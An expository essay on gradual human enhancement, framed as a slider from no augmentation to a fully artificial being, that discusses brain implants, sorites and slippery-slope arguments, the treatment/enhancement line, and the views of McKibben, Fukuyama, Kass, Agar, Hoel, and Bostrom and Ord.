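# Gradual human enhancement and the missing stopping point

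## The slider and the three claims made about it

Human enhancement is the use of medical or technical means to improve a human capacity beyond what health requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) uses essentially this as its standard definition, and its examples include cosmetic surgery, doping in sport, drugs that improve memory or mood, and genetic changes that would lengthen life. Engineers usually speak of augmentation when the means are devices worn on the body or placed inside it. Much of the debate concerns single practices, such as doping by athletes or prescribing to people who are not ill.

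The whole series of possible interventions raises a different problem. Suppose that each one is harmless and useful on its own, that each prepares the way for a slightly stronger one, and that people who take the stronger one get ahead of those who don't. It is then unclear where the series ends, or whether anyone along the way would have a reason to stop. Some people conclude that society should draw a line. Others would continue and judge each step as it comes. Still others doubt that anyone will really choose, because they expect competition to settle the matter.

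We can picture gradual enhancement as a slider that runs from 0, a person with no augmentation, to 100, a being in whom almost nothing of the original human remains.

| Setting | What the person has |
|---|---|
| 0 | No augmentation |
| 5 | Glasses, and coffee in the morning |
| 15 | Stimulant drugs, taken by a healthy person to concentrate for longer |
| 25 | A genome that the parents selected from among several embryos |
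| 40 | A brain implant that restores lost speech |
| 60 | A brain implant that adds memory to a healthy brain |
| 85 | Added parts that do most of the thinking |
| 100 | No biological parts |

The numbers only put the examples in a rough order and don't measure anything. Between any two rows, one can imagine any number of further settings, such as a slightly larger dose, a few more electrodes, or an implant that takes over one more task.

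The slider appears to have no single author. Nick Nagel describes a similar game, which he calls the Augmentation Gambit, in *The Zero Sum Soul*, a post on a personal blog. A person receives a titanium hip, then a prosthetic leg wired to the brain, and Nagel asks along the way whether we would still call this a person with the same consciousness. *how humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers the slider's upper settings. It describes an implant that engineers upgrade in small increments, so that the owner has time to adjust, until most of the owner's consciousness comes from the implant and the biological brain can be discarded. The journalist Ashlee Vance reports in *The Merge* that Silicon Valley uses that name for the moment when flesh and machine, and human and artificial intelligence, become one.

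### Which settings exist

Brain implants show roughly how far real devices have come. The best-documented user is a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that attacks the nerve cells controlling movement. It has left him paralysed and badly impaired his speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how software turns the activity around 256 electrodes in his speech motor cortex into words on a screen. Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, rated 92% of them at least mostly correct, and kept a full-time job. His electrodes connect to the computer by wires through the skin. In September 2026 Paradromics, a company in Texas, announced that the first person to receive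 its fully implanted wireless device had used it to talk to her grandchildren by phone.

Some of these devices are now leaving the laboratory. In March 2026 China's drug regulator approved the sale of a Neuracle Technology implant that controls a robotic glove for adults with partial paralysis after a spinal cord injury, according to Bloomberg's *China approves first brain-computer interface product for commercial use*. Surgeons in Shanghai carried out the first commercial operation on 13 July, according to *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026), from the state outlet China Economic Net. In the United States, Elon Musk's company Neuralink received permission in November to begin a "pivotal" trial in people with ALS, according to Dent's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). The results of such a trial can support an application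 to sell the device, but Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, cautions that the implant remains investigational. Neuralink says it has had more than 30 participants to date.

Memory implants are much further behind. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a 2026 review, cites first human trials in which memory improved by 35–37%, but the groups were small, and the review recommends larger trials before generalising from the results. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, another 2026 review, calls the current approaches "still largely exploratory". It describes them as devices for people whose memory has suffered from injury or disease, so an implant that gives a healthy person extra memory (setting 60) is not yet available.

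Real implants therefore stand at about setting 40, and their users are patients. This limits enhancement less than it might seem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that no technology is an enhancement in itself. Ankle surgery is treatment for an injured cyclist and enhancement for a healthy one who wants an edge. Most tools with enhancing uses will therefore arrive as therapies, and healthy people who want them will look for ways to get them. Paradromics already describes its platform as designed to "restore and enhance" human capabilities, though so far it has demonstrated only restoration.

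### Logic, motive and value

People who find the slider worrying usually believe three things about it at once.

One is a claim of logic: no setting is a natural boundary. Wherever one puts a finger on the scale, the next setting up is so similar that no fact about bodies or minds seems to separate the two. (The line between treatment and enhancement is the best-known candidate for such a fact.)

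Another claim, about motive, is that each step is tempting, especially when rivals take it. A student may have no interest in a drug that adds an hour of concentration until half the class is using it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, athletes who gain an advantage by breaking the rules can put pressure on others to break them too.

The last claim is a value judgment, that the far end of the slider is bad. Scientific American's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* gives one reason. If the mind depends on a well-functioning brain, then a person who replaces too much of the brain with microchips will "at some point" die of it, however well the resulting machine performs. The phrase "at some point" doesn't specify how much is too much. Someone can be quite sure that setting 100 is a disaster and have no idea whether the trouble begins at 60 or at 95.

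The worry needs all three claims, which is easiest to see by removing them one at a time.

The claim of logic would no longer hold if scientists had established beyond doubt that consciousness depended on one small structure in the brain. The steps would be as attractive as before and the far end as bad, but everyone would know where to stop. Getting people to respect that limit might still be hard, particularly if they had rivals, but that would be the familiar problem of enforcing a rule whose content nobody disputes.

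The claim of logic can be true without the motive, as it is with hot baths. No exact temperature separates a warm bath from a scalding one, and scalding baths are bad. Nobody worries about the slope between them, because bathers stop wanting more heat well before it injures them. Similarly, if most people had enough enhancement at setting 20 and lost nothing when a neighbour went to 30, the slider would stop without a boundary.

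The LessWrong post drops the claim about value and keeps the others. It, too, describes a series of small, welcome increments that ends with no biological brain, but it presents this as a route to immortality. Gradual steps are convenient for someone who wants to reach setting 100.

Each claim can be false while the others are true, so evidence for one does little to support the others. A survey that found students taking stimulants because their classmates did would support the claim about motive, but it would not be evidence about whether a natural boundary exists or whether the far end is bad. People tend to confuse the three claims in conversation, and someone who has just heard a convincing account of competitive pressure may feel that someone has proved the far end is terrible.

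### The sorites form

The claim of logic relies on the sorites argument, which is very old and named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that is not a heap into one, so a million grains are not a heap. Each step seems acceptable, but the conclusion is absurd.

For the slider, let A(k) stand for "setting k is acceptable". The argument then runs:

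1. A(0).
2. For every k from 0 to 99, if A(k), then A(k+1).
3. Therefore A(100).

The second line, the tolerance premise, combines a hundred conditional statements. From A(0) and "if A(0), then A(1)" we get A(1), from A(1) and the next conditional we get A(2), and after a hundred applications we get A(100). The derivation is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

The same chain also works in reverse for someone who is certain that setting 100 is unacceptable. If A(99) were true, the tolerance premise would make A(100) true as well. A(100) is false, so A(99) is false. The same reasoning rules out 98, then 97, and so on down to setting 1, including the glasses and coffee at setting 5. An opponent of enhancement might be content to stop there, but the reasoning applies to setting 0 too. It implies that a person with no augmentation at all is unacceptable, which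 nobody believes.

So the tolerance premise favours neither side. A reader who is surest about the bottom of the scale will use it to approve everything, and a reader who is surest about the top will use it to forbid everything. Together, the two directions show that three statements cannot all be true: setting 0 is acceptable, setting 100 is not, and no single step makes the difference. Hardly anyone will reject the first. Rejecting the second means accepting setting 100. The remaining option is to reject the third, which is the tolerance premise, but in ordinary two-valued logic this has the strange consequence that some setting is acceptable while the next is not. Philosophers disagree about how to respond to this.

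The tolerance premise is also stronger than the claim that no setting is a natural boundary, although the two are easy to confuse. Some steps may matter even if no setting stands out. Suppose that each step takes away one hundredth of something a person cares about, such as their ability to feel at home among unaugmented people. Nobody would notice a loss of that size, and no step would look different from the one before it, but after a hundred steps the ability would be gone. Every step does some harm, and a person could reasonably hold that the harm becomes too great somewhere along the way. The slider alone does not establish that a difference nobody can see is one that doesn't matter, so that conclusion needs a further argument.

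### Two kinds of slippery slope

In a slippery slope argument, someone objects to a first step because they think it will lead to a bad last one. "Lead to" can mean two things here, and the objection depends on which is meant.

In the logical version, the reasons for accepting the first step also apply to the next, so anyone who accepts the first must accept the next to be consistent. Imagine a regulator who allows a memory implant for a healthy woman of seventy because it restores the memory she had at forty. The same reason appears to cover a man of sixty, and then a man of fifty. If the man of fifty is allowed an implant, it is hard to justify denying one to a colleague of forty whose memory is poor. The strength of the argument does not depend on whether a second patient ever applies, because it involves no prediction. A critic must either identify a relevant difference between two neighbouring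 cases or explain why a line may be drawn without one.

In the causal version, the first step makes the next more likely, whatever the reasons for either. Surgeons gain practice, prices fall, manufacturers look for a larger market than the severely paralysed, and people get used to seeing implants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry connects fears of a slippery slope in this debate with the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which combined talk of "better people" with socially biased control over who had children.

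A causal slope is a forecast, and its probability depends a good deal on the number of steps. If each of a hundred steps has a 99% chance of following the one before, the chance of reaching the last is about 37% (0.99^100). If each has a 99.9% chance, it is about 90%. Hardly anyone could tell a 99% chance from a 99.9% chance by looking at a single step, so a feeling that the next step is likely isn't enough to be confident that the last one will or won't happen. The chances may also change along the way, rising as rivals respond to one another or falling as the remaining benefits shrink.

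Answering one version of the slope argument may not answer the other. If someone shows that restoring speech differs in principle from adding memory, that removes the logical slope between them, but surgeons who learned from the first operation will still be able to attempt the second. People can also drift past a limit they know about, as drivers do when they speed.

### More than one scale

The slider is a seriously limited picture because augmentation does not lie along one line. In *15 Years of Augmented Human(s) Research*, a study of papers from a conference series on the subject, Villa and El Ali (2026) define the field as restoring or extending physical, cognitive, affective, sensory and social capabilities. They add that devices differ in how closely they join with the user, from external tools to systems that feel like part of the self. They also concede that critics can call the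 field's core concepts broad and vague.

Separating these dimensions puts several of the sample settings out of order. The man in the study by Card and colleagues has electrodes in his brain that give him part of an ability most people already have. A healthy coffee drinker has no device and performs slightly above her usual level for an hour or two. He ranks far above her in machinery but below her in capacity beyond health. A child from a selected embryo has no added parts, and someone else made the choice.

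A single scale also hides trade-offs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of faster reflexes, which might help a military pilot in combat but make a commercial pilot more prone to error. Both pilots would move up the slider by the same amount. A longer life with a longer period of frailty would also count as progress. A step that brings such a loss may not be tempting at all, which weakens the claim about motive at that point. A person could also change a lot in one respect and not in others, for instance by accepting any improvement in eyesight but refusing anything that affects memory.

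This complicates the argument but does not defeat it, because one can run the sorites along any single dimension. For example, the share of a person's thinking done by added parts can rise from none to all in steps as small as one likes, regardless of any changes to the person's eyes.

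## The case for drawing a line, at the start or part-way

Anyone who accepts setting 0 and is sure that setting 100 would be a disaster has to reject the tolerance premise and hold that people should stop somewhere in between. Writers who take this view disagree about where. Some want to stop before the first step of a certain kind, because they doubt that anyone will stop later. Others would allow a good deal of enhancement, as long as it doesn't take people far beyond what humans can do now.

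### Before the first step

In *Enough: Staying Human in an Engineered Age* (2003), the environmental writer Bill McKibben argues for stopping early. He opposes germline engineering, which changes an embryo's DNA so that the child and all its descendants carry the change. He objects to little else in medicine. In his essay *Design-a-kid* (2003), he accepts gene therapy that puts healthy genes into a sick patient, and embryo screening that lets couples who carry a serious genetic disease pick an embryo that won't develop it.

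McKibben draws the line at rewriting an embryo's DNA, rather than at a particular degree of enhancement. Under his rule, parents may pick an embryo free of cystic fibrosis but may not add a gene for cheerfulness to that embryo. This limit is unusually clear because a laboratory has either rewritten the DNA or it hasn't. Taken literally, it also forbids rewriting an embryo's DNA to remove a disease, for which McKibben offers screening as a substitute.

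McKibben would stop there because he expects an arms race. Gessert, who reviewed the book for Leonardo Digital Reviews, writes that parents in such a race must either engineer their children or practise a neglect comparable to child abuse, and that more advanced models follow every engineered baby. McKibben warns that these parents will make strategic choices rather than moral ones. David Gelernter gives an example in a review for Wired, excerpted on a Seton Hill University blog (2003). Parents who buy their child 25 extra IQ points can count on a 50-point boost being available by the time that child has children, so they have "just made Junior obsolete". No level of enhancement would therefore end the race.

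But Junior still has his 25 points. He has lost only his lead, so the argument applies to traits whose value lies in being ahead of other people. In *Random Genes vs. Designer Kids*, an exchange with McKibben, the journalist Ronald Bailey imagines genes that protect a child from colon cancer, Alzheimer's, AIDS and the common cold. A child with that protection loses nothing when a classmate gets a stronger version, so her parents could buy it and stop. A likely arms race in intelligence is a reason to be wary of engineering intelligence, but McKibben needs another argument to rule out all germline engineering.

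McKibben also argues that the first step may weaken people's ability to refuse the second. He thinks humans are special because they can hold back. A beaver that hears water trickling through its dam has to plug the leak. People build dams too, but they also campaign against them, and in 1999 the US government blew up a working one, the Edwards Dam in Maine, to make way for fish. McKibben thinks engineered people would be less able to hold back. A runner whose parents designed her for athletics won't question herself at mile 23 of a marathon, and she will choose more speed for her own children. He concludes that once enhancement starts, there will be "no way, and no reason, to turn back".

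If that is right, it is a strong reason to draw the line early, because the people who had to draw it later would be worse at it. The Edwards Dam would then be a poor model, since Americans could decide to remove it only because it had not changed what they wanted. But the argument depends on how strongly genes determine what people want. Bailey points out that a woman whose cells produce the proteins for perfect pitch is free to ignore them, like anyone who has the same genes by chance. McKibben's argument may not need genes to have such tight control. A gene that made most people slightly keener on improvement would make a vote to stop slightly harder to win in every generation. However, this applies only to genes that affect temperament, and not to a gene for resisting colds.

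One of McKibben's objections in *Enough* doesn't depend on an arms race or a slippery slope. He describes a girl who is unaccountably happy at sixteen and can't tell whether she is falling in love or whether the artificial chromosome her parents bought is producing more serotonin. Unlike someone taking Prozac, she can't stop. Bailey replies that a naturally cheerful girl didn't choose her serotonin either, and proposes asking whether a reasonable person would consent to a given trait. Gessert finds McKibben's idea of a true, unengineered self "nostalgic and dubious".

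Both replies have some force, but one difference remains. In the engineered case, somebody else made the choice for their own reasons, and it lasts the child's lifetime. Bailey's test is easy to apply to immunity to cancer, but harder to apply to the child whom devout parents make "even more religious", an example McKibben takes from Gregory Stock, a supporter of the technology. If McKibben is right about such children, the first step is wrong in itself, and what comes after hardly matters. But this objection concerns what parents do to children, so it does not apply to an adult who pays for her own removable implant, even if the implant enhances her far more than any embryo has been enhanced.

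The political scientist Francis Fukuyama worries less about a race than about inattention. In *Transhumanism* (2004), written for a Foreign Policy series on the world's most dangerous ideas, he chose the movement that wants to free humans from their biological limits. He expects people to "nibble at biotechnology's tempting offerings" rather than convert to the movement suddenly, and to overlook the moral harm because the project looks so reasonable in small increments.

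He thinks people would miss the downsides partly because human traits come in packages. Without aggression we couldn't defend ourselves, he writes, and without jealousy we would never feel love. Someone who judges an offer by its label, "less jealousy", will overlook what else goes with it. This is a good reason to be slow about changing temperament, but a weaker reason to refuse better hearing, and it doesn't tell anyone at which setting to stop.

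Fukuyama worries most that enhancement will undermine equality. He argues that liberal societies have drawn a "red line around the human being", and that everyone inside it has the same rights, whatever their talents, because everyone shares a human essence. People who modify that essence may claim more rights than those they leave behind. In a reply that Macmillan's *Francis Fukuyama* pairs with the essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that beings without a human essence can also have intrinsic value. His objection counts against the idea of an essence, but it doesn't settle what rights enhanced people would claim or whether they would be entitled to them.

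Leon Kass, a physician who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics in the United States, does not oppose biotechnology in general. In *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, he argues that the deepest source of public anxiety about biotechnology is its use to pursue "perfection" of body and mind. According to The New Atlantis, *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report the council published under Kass, examines the aspirations that the new technologies promise to satisfy, whereas most assessments would list the pros and cons of each technology. Schaub, a contributor to the journal, names four of these aspirations: better children, superior performance, ageless bodies and happy souls. She adds that the report leads readers to doubt whether such biotechnologies would really satisfy anyone.

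This approach suits a problem made of small steps. A committee that examines one drug at a time will usually find the next one minor. If it examines the wish for better children, it considers the whole series at once and can see that the wish has no natural end, because any child could be better still.

Kass also has a criterion for telling good improvement from bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that education and training work through "speech and deeds" that the learner can understand, while a biomedical enhancement acts on someone who "plays no role at all". Critics answer that a person who has thought about a drug and freely chosen it has played a role. The criterion also draws the line very low, since coffee works on a drinker who contributes nothing except swallowing it. The list of technologies that trouble Kass, as given in Reason's *On Human Dignity*,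 starts low too, with growth hormone for taller children, stimulants for exams, antidepressants and Viagra. Replying that coffee does the same thing to a smaller degree restarts the sorites argument, with coffee as the first step.

### Treatment and enhancement

Almost everyone in this debate, including Kass, welcomes new tools for healing, so the obvious place for a line is where healing ends. "Beyond therapy" refers to what lies past that point. Doctors and insurers already use this line, but only to limit what they owe people. A patient has no right to demand an enhancement from a doctor, and a fair insurance plan may exclude it.

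The line between treatment and enhancement would need to be quite robust to stop gradual enhancement, and *Beyond Therapy* itself has a section on the distinction's limitations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes three accounts of where treatment stops. Vaccines are a good test of these accounts because they improve healthy people, yet hardly anyone would exclude them from medicine. So are interventions such as growth hormone, which have one use for the sick and another for the healthy.

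According to the *professional domain* account, a treatment is whatever the standards of the health professions endorse. Vaccines count as treatment because doctors endorse them, but a memory implant for healthy people would also count once a professional body approved it. Growth hormone for a short, healthy child is an enhancement only as long as specialists classify it as one. Doctors disagree about the goals of their work, and historians and sociologists of medicine have described how readily the professions turn new problems into medical ones. A line drawn by the professions will therefore tend to shift as medical practice moves toward greater enhancement.

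The *normal function* account is meant to provide a firmer line. On this account, a healthy person can do what people of the same age and sex can typically do. Treatment brings patients back into that range, and within it to the level they were born to reach. Anything that takes them higher is an enhancement. The stages of enhancement run to the top of their own potential, beyond it, to the top of their group, to the top of the species, and past that.

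Limiting medicine to restoring what is normal for a person's age does stop some logical slopes. If a woman of seventy has a memory typical for her age, an implant that restores the memory she had at forty is an enhancement, and a regulator who refuses it never has to consider the next case, a man of sixty. But vaccines are a problem for this limit, because they can raise resistance to disease above the normal range. If medicine may do that, exceeding the normal range can't be what puts an intervention outside medicine. The limit also gives odd results for devices that restore a function and then exceed it. Because walkers get tired, it seems to imply that a powered wheelchair should slow down after the distance at which a walker would.

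If treatment aims to bring people up to the average, a brilliant mathematician left with average abilities after an accident has no claim to it. Yet most people would want to restore her former abilities. According to the entry, if her former level is a proper goal of medicine for her, then raising everyone else to it should count as proper health care too. The boundary of health care then moves up until it excludes only capacities that no human has ever had.

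Under the *disease-based* account, treatments respond to diseases and disabilities that a doctor can diagnose, while enhancements act on healthy traits. Growth hormone is a treatment for a child who lacks it and an enhancement for one who doesn't. Vaccines count as treatments if protection against a diagnosable risk is a response to disease, even when it leaves people with better resistance than normal. But memory fails predictably with age, so by the same reasoning an implant at forty might count as protection against the decline at seventy. Doctors can also define new diseases. Cosmetic surgeons already justify operations as relief for psychological suffering, and insurers ask for a diagnosis before they pay.

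Interventions that can both treat and enhance create a practical problem, even where the definition works well. Most are first developed as therapies, so restricting their development would achieve little, and policy would have to control who gets access to them afterwards. Sometimes the enhancement use comes first. The entry cites work on a type of brain stimulation that researchers first tested on healthy people, to see whether it made them more creative, and that was later used in therapy.

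Despite these problems, the distinction between treatment and enhancement is still meaningful. The entry points out that one technology having two uses "does nothing to collapse the logical distinction between those uses". Surgeons can tell whether a cyclist has an injured ankle. Setting a broken leg is treatment on all three accounts, and extra memory for a healthy young adult is enhancement until somebody changes the standards or defines a new disease. A rule can use a distinction that is clear in most cases, name vaccines as an exception, and leave the remaining borderline cases to a committee, much as insurance plans already do.

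The reply successfully defends the distinction between treatment and enhancement as a guide to what doctors owe patients, which is how it is already used. The distinction is less useful for stopping the slider. It takes a separate argument to get from "no doctor owes you this" to "you shouldn't have it". The distinction also sorts interventions by their purpose, and a purpose can be medical at any setting. A man with a slow brain disease might have surgeons replace each failing part with a device that does the same work and no more. Every operation would be a treatment, so if the disease went on long enough, he would reach setting 100 without a single enhancement.

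### Stopping part-way

In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Agar defends moderate enhancement, which improves significant abilities to levels within or just beyond what is currently possible for humans. He rejects radical enhancement, which improves them to levels far beyond that. For example, a drug that gave an ordinary person the memory of the best living memoriser would be moderate, while an implant that let its owner absorb the twenty volumes of the Oxford English Dictionary in minutes would be radical.

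This boundary is roughly where the normal function account ends up once it allows for champions. It handles vaccines well, because a smallpox vaccine gave healthy people an immunity that survivors already had, which was within what was possible for humans. Bailey's genes for a stronger immune system would probably fall within the boundary too, since, as he notes, many children have such capacities naturally.

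One of Agar's reasons for drawing a line is that radical enhancement would change a person's values so much that her earlier life would seem boring and irrelevant to her. She would have little reason to revisit memories of achievements that now looked trivial, so those memories would fade. Agar thinks this comes close to the death of her earlier self, and that bringing it about is imprudent. She might well be delighted with her new values afterwards, but he thinks she should decide by the values she has now.

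Growing up looks like a counterexample to Agar's worry. Few adults are still proud of having learned to tie their shoes, and we don't mourn the toddlers who were proud of it. But children who grow up join the adults who raised them, and they never had to decide, with settled adult values, to become someone else. Agar's worry seems most plausible when a grown person changes suddenly. Its implications are less clear when a change of the same size takes eighty years.

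Agar's second reason concerns everyone else. He argues in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that enough cognitive enhancement would probably create "post-persons", beings with higher moral status than persons. On this view, a being with higher status has a stronger claim to help, and harming it requires a stronger justification.

Another philosopher, Allen Buchanan, doubts that anything could have a higher moral status than a person. On his view, personhood is a threshold. Any being that can reason about what to do, and answer to others for it, is a person, and reasoning better doesn't raise its status. That is why quick and slow thinkers are moral equals. Agar answers that this equality could hold across the human range and still fail far above it, just as a language school can teach students with different levels of Spanish in one intermediate class and still have an advanced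 class.

It is hard to say what a post-person would have that we lack, as Agar expects. If the missing thing is a way of reasoning, anyone who properly understood it would already have it. So he argues from the cases we know. Many philosophers recognise three levels of moral status: rocks, which have none, sentient animals such as sheep, and persons. Practical reasoning, like mathematics, has no known upper limit, and he thinks it would be surprising if no fourth level existed anywhere beyond our own abilities.

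Agar then supposes that post-persons arrive and behave impeccably. Fukuyama had feared that posthumans would enslave humans, but Agar's post-persons take only what morality allows them, which may be a lot. Humans conduct painful and lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and find this acceptable. They would not accept such experiments on an unwilling person, however great the benefit to other people. Agar suspects that persons have this protection only because nothing currently ranks above them morally. If so, they would lose it when post-persons appeared, and ordinary humans, as close relatives of post-persons, might be ideal subjects for their medical research. Humans could expect little in return. No doctor would treat a monkey with Parkinson's disease before a human patient, even though monkeys suffered to make the therapy possible. Since nobody has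 a duty to create post-persons, Agar concludes that we should not risk creating them.

The argument from three known levels is thin. Agar calls it "moderately strong" and compares it with the case for intelligent life on other planets, which rests on a single example. Each step between the known levels also adds a new ability, since sheep can feel, unlike rocks, and persons can reason about what to do, unlike sheep. A post-person, as far as anyone can describe it, would have more of an ability that persons already have. The comparison with monkeys will persuade only readers who think the experiments on monkeys are permissible. Someone who thinks they are wrong may conclude that superior intelligence never justifies treating others that way.

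If Agar is right all the same, the slider has a natural boundary. A school treats the weakest student in the advanced Spanish class very differently from the best student in the intermediate class, even though the first knows only slightly more Spanish. Similarly, one small step somewhere above the human range would change what others may do to a person, or what that person may do to them. The claim of logic would then be false. But the boundary would be little help in choosing a setting, because people below it can't see it. They could only keep well away from where it might be.

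Agar's third reason is that human science and human feats would lose their meaning for those who can no longer take part. Radically enhanced scientists might develop theories that nobody else could follow. The unenhanced would then have to accept on authority the answers to questions about humanity's origins and its place in the universe. Agar thinks sports spectators care about a performance because they can accurately imagine themselves in the performer's place, which they couldn't do with someone who runs at 100 miles an hour.

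The point about science is the weaker of the two, since most people already take modern physics on authority and don't seem to find life less meaningful for it. In sport, crowds watch sprinters even though motorcycles are faster, which supports Agar's view that people care about feats on a human scale. But it also suggests that people would still care about those feats after faster beings arrived.

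### Shakespeare as a measure

The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel also wants to stop part-way, but chooses the stopping point differently. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, an essay in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, he proposes a "Shakespeare Test" for any imagined civilisation, based on whether aspects of Shakespeare's work are still reflected in it and whether its people could still appreciate the plays. If families, lovers and enemies had changed so much that Shakespeare had nothing to say about them, Hoel would call the result a horror, however well the inhabitants were doing by their own standards.

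The test is surprisingly permissive about bodies. Hoel would accept humans who colonise the galaxy, stay healthy into their hundreds, or use gene editing to fix genetic diseases. He would even accept immortal humans, since many of the characters in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* are immortal.

Hoel objects to the changes he expects designer children to cause in how people relate to one another. He starts from the rule in evolutionary biology that a gene for altruism spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to others, *r* is how closely they are related to the altruist, and *c* is the cost to the altruist. Some biologists add a term for benefits to the whole group, so that altruism can also spread among unrelated people. Hoel argues that parents who choose a child's genes will consider the cost to the child but ignore the benefit to the group. He expects them to prefer intelligence to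 empathy and athleticism to bravery, and over time to undo what selection between groups had built up.

That story is only a guess about what parents would do, as is a different one from the geneticist Dean Hamer. McKibben quotes him imagining a couple who choose an altruism level for their baby somewhere between Mother Teresa and the most cutthroat CEO.

Hoel's other example bears more directly on the slider. Surgeons once treated severe epilepsy by cutting the bridge between the two halves of the brain, and patients sometimes behaved afterwards as though they had two streams of consciousness. Hoel infers that if someone slowly restored the connection, the two streams would become one at some unknown point. The same should then happen if engineers connected two people's brains and slowly increased the bandwidth. One increase would merge the two minds, even though it resembled the increase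 before it. As with Agar's post-persons, the boundary is real but its location is unknown, and in this case crossing it might kill somebody.

The test is imprecise as a general measure. Hoel admits that what counts as human is "awfully subjective". Appreciation of Shakespeare is also a matter of degree. Most readers today need footnotes and their descendants may need more, with no clear point at which he becomes obsolete. One commenter on the essay rejected the goal of staying human, arguing that humanness includes the short-sightedness with which people are destroying other species and their own life-support systems, so the best hope might be to become less human. Hoel partly concedes this, acknowledging that a future that passes his test could contain religious wars and even another holocaust.

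But the test has one clear advantage over Agar's rule. Shakespeare's plays stay where they are.

### A limit that moves

Agar defines moderate enhancement by what is *currently* possible for human beings, and each enhancement that people adopt changes what is currently possible. Suppose that the longest human lives last about 120 years and that "just beyond" means five years more. A treatment that extends life to 125 is moderate. Once people live to 125, a treatment that extends life to 130 is moderate too. A lifespan of 1,000 years, which everyone in the debate would call radical, takes 176 such steps, and none of them breaks the rule. Some transhumanists now recommend this route. Read this way, Agar's rule limits the size of each step but sets no stopping point.

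The simplest solution is to keep the baseline constant. "Currently" would always mean the early twenty-first century, and an enhancement would be radical if it went far beyond what humans could do at that time, no matter what had become normal since. A 1,000-year life would count as radical however slowly people approached it, though a 125-year life might not.

This stops the drift, though it leaves the limit vague. Nobody can say whether "just beyond" ends at 125 years or at 128, but a law would have to pick a figure. A harder problem is that only some of Agar's reasons support a fixed baseline.

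Agar's worry about losing touch with one's own values is relative to the person. Someone born in 2150 into a population that lives to 200 has plans, memories and heroes suited to that lifespan. A step to 205 wouldn't cut her off from any of them, and Agar himself would have her judge by the values she already has. To her, the limits of people long dead are a historical curiosity. The worry about feats and science is relative in much the same way, since she admires what the best of her contemporaries can do and can follow their theories. She may no longer be able to appreciate Shakespeare, but then she won't miss him. Hoel's test sets a fixed standard, but it has the same weakness in practice, because only people who still appreciate the plays have a reason to apply it.

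The argument from moral status, by contrast, supports a fixed limit. If some level of reasoning makes a being a post-person, that level doesn't rise as other people become cleverer. The argument also gives a better reason than nostalgia for choosing today's humans as the baseline rather than the humans of 2150. Buchanan and Agar disagree about what lies above the present human range, but they agree that all persons within it are equals, so a society that stays inside the range runs no risk of creating anyone who outranks the rest. However, the argument covers only the mental capacities on which moral status might depend, so it gives no reason to rule out a 1,000-year life with an ordinary mind. The case for a fixed limit then rests mainly on the most speculative of Agar's three arguments, and the woman in 2150 would have to find it convincing enough to refuse a small improvement that everyone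 around her considers moderate.

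## The case for going on step by step

Perhaps the woman in 2150 has no reason to refuse. Supporters of gradual enhancement hold that people don't need to choose a stopping point in advance. They can judge each improvement when it becomes available, take it if it looks good, and stop if the results are bad. To defend this view, supporters have to show that there is no special reason to think the present level is the right one, and that a long series of small steps avoids the harms Agar expects from one large step.

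### The reversal test

People tend to prefer what they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a study of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. The researchers offered both groups six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In that other group, 58.3% chose to keep what they had, and 5.8% chose the reliable service.

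The philosophers Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as wrongly judging an option to be better because it is the existing one. They suspect that this bias explains much of the opposition to enhancement, and they propose a way to detect it. Suppose someone thinks that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall, even if the method were safe and affordable. Almost no one thinks that lowering it would be good either, so the opponent must believe that the present level is a local optimum, where any small change up or down would make things worse. Bostrom and Ord argue that the opponent then has to explain why the optimum lies exactly where people happen to be, and that an opponent who can't do so is probably biased.

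A graph of how good the consequences are at each level of intelligence will usually have only a few peaks. A level that nobody chose for its consequences therefore probably lies on a slope, where either a small increase or a small decrease in intelligence would make the consequences better.

Sometimes an opponent of enhancement can explain why a trait is already at its best level. Evolution probably produced a good ratio of heart size to body size, because people with a worse ratio would have had fewer children. Bostrom and Ord don't think this explanation works for intelligence. A bigger brain used energy that our ancestors could hardly spare, and a bigger head made birth more dangerous, but food is now easy to get and surgeons can perform caesareans. Evolution also favours traits that lead to the most descendants, and those traits don't necessarily make anyone's life go well.

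The disruption caused by a change may also outweigh its benefits. The United States, for example, keeps its old units of measurement, although few people doubt that the metric system is better. Bostrom and Ord reply that schools would have to adapt to cleverer pupils only once, whereas the benefits would be permanent. An opponent might also object that enhancement is risky because nobody can predict what a more intelligent society would be like. But the surprises could be good as well as bad, and cleverer people might be better at preventing pandemics. Some philosophers hold that we have duties only to people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, so nobody has a duty to create cleverer children. But this argument does not apply to enhancing existing adults, and hardly any adult would choose to become slightly less intelligent.

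Several of these replies depend on weighing costs against benefits by intuition, where the bias could return. Bostrom and Ord therefore add a *double reversal test*. In their example, a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and threatens everyone with mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning unless somebody intervenes. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd for the authorities to add more poison to keep intelligence where it is. But leaving the water alone has the same result as if people had taken the therapy without ever being poisoned, so anyone who welcomes that result has a strong reason to welcome the therapy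 even where there is no poison.

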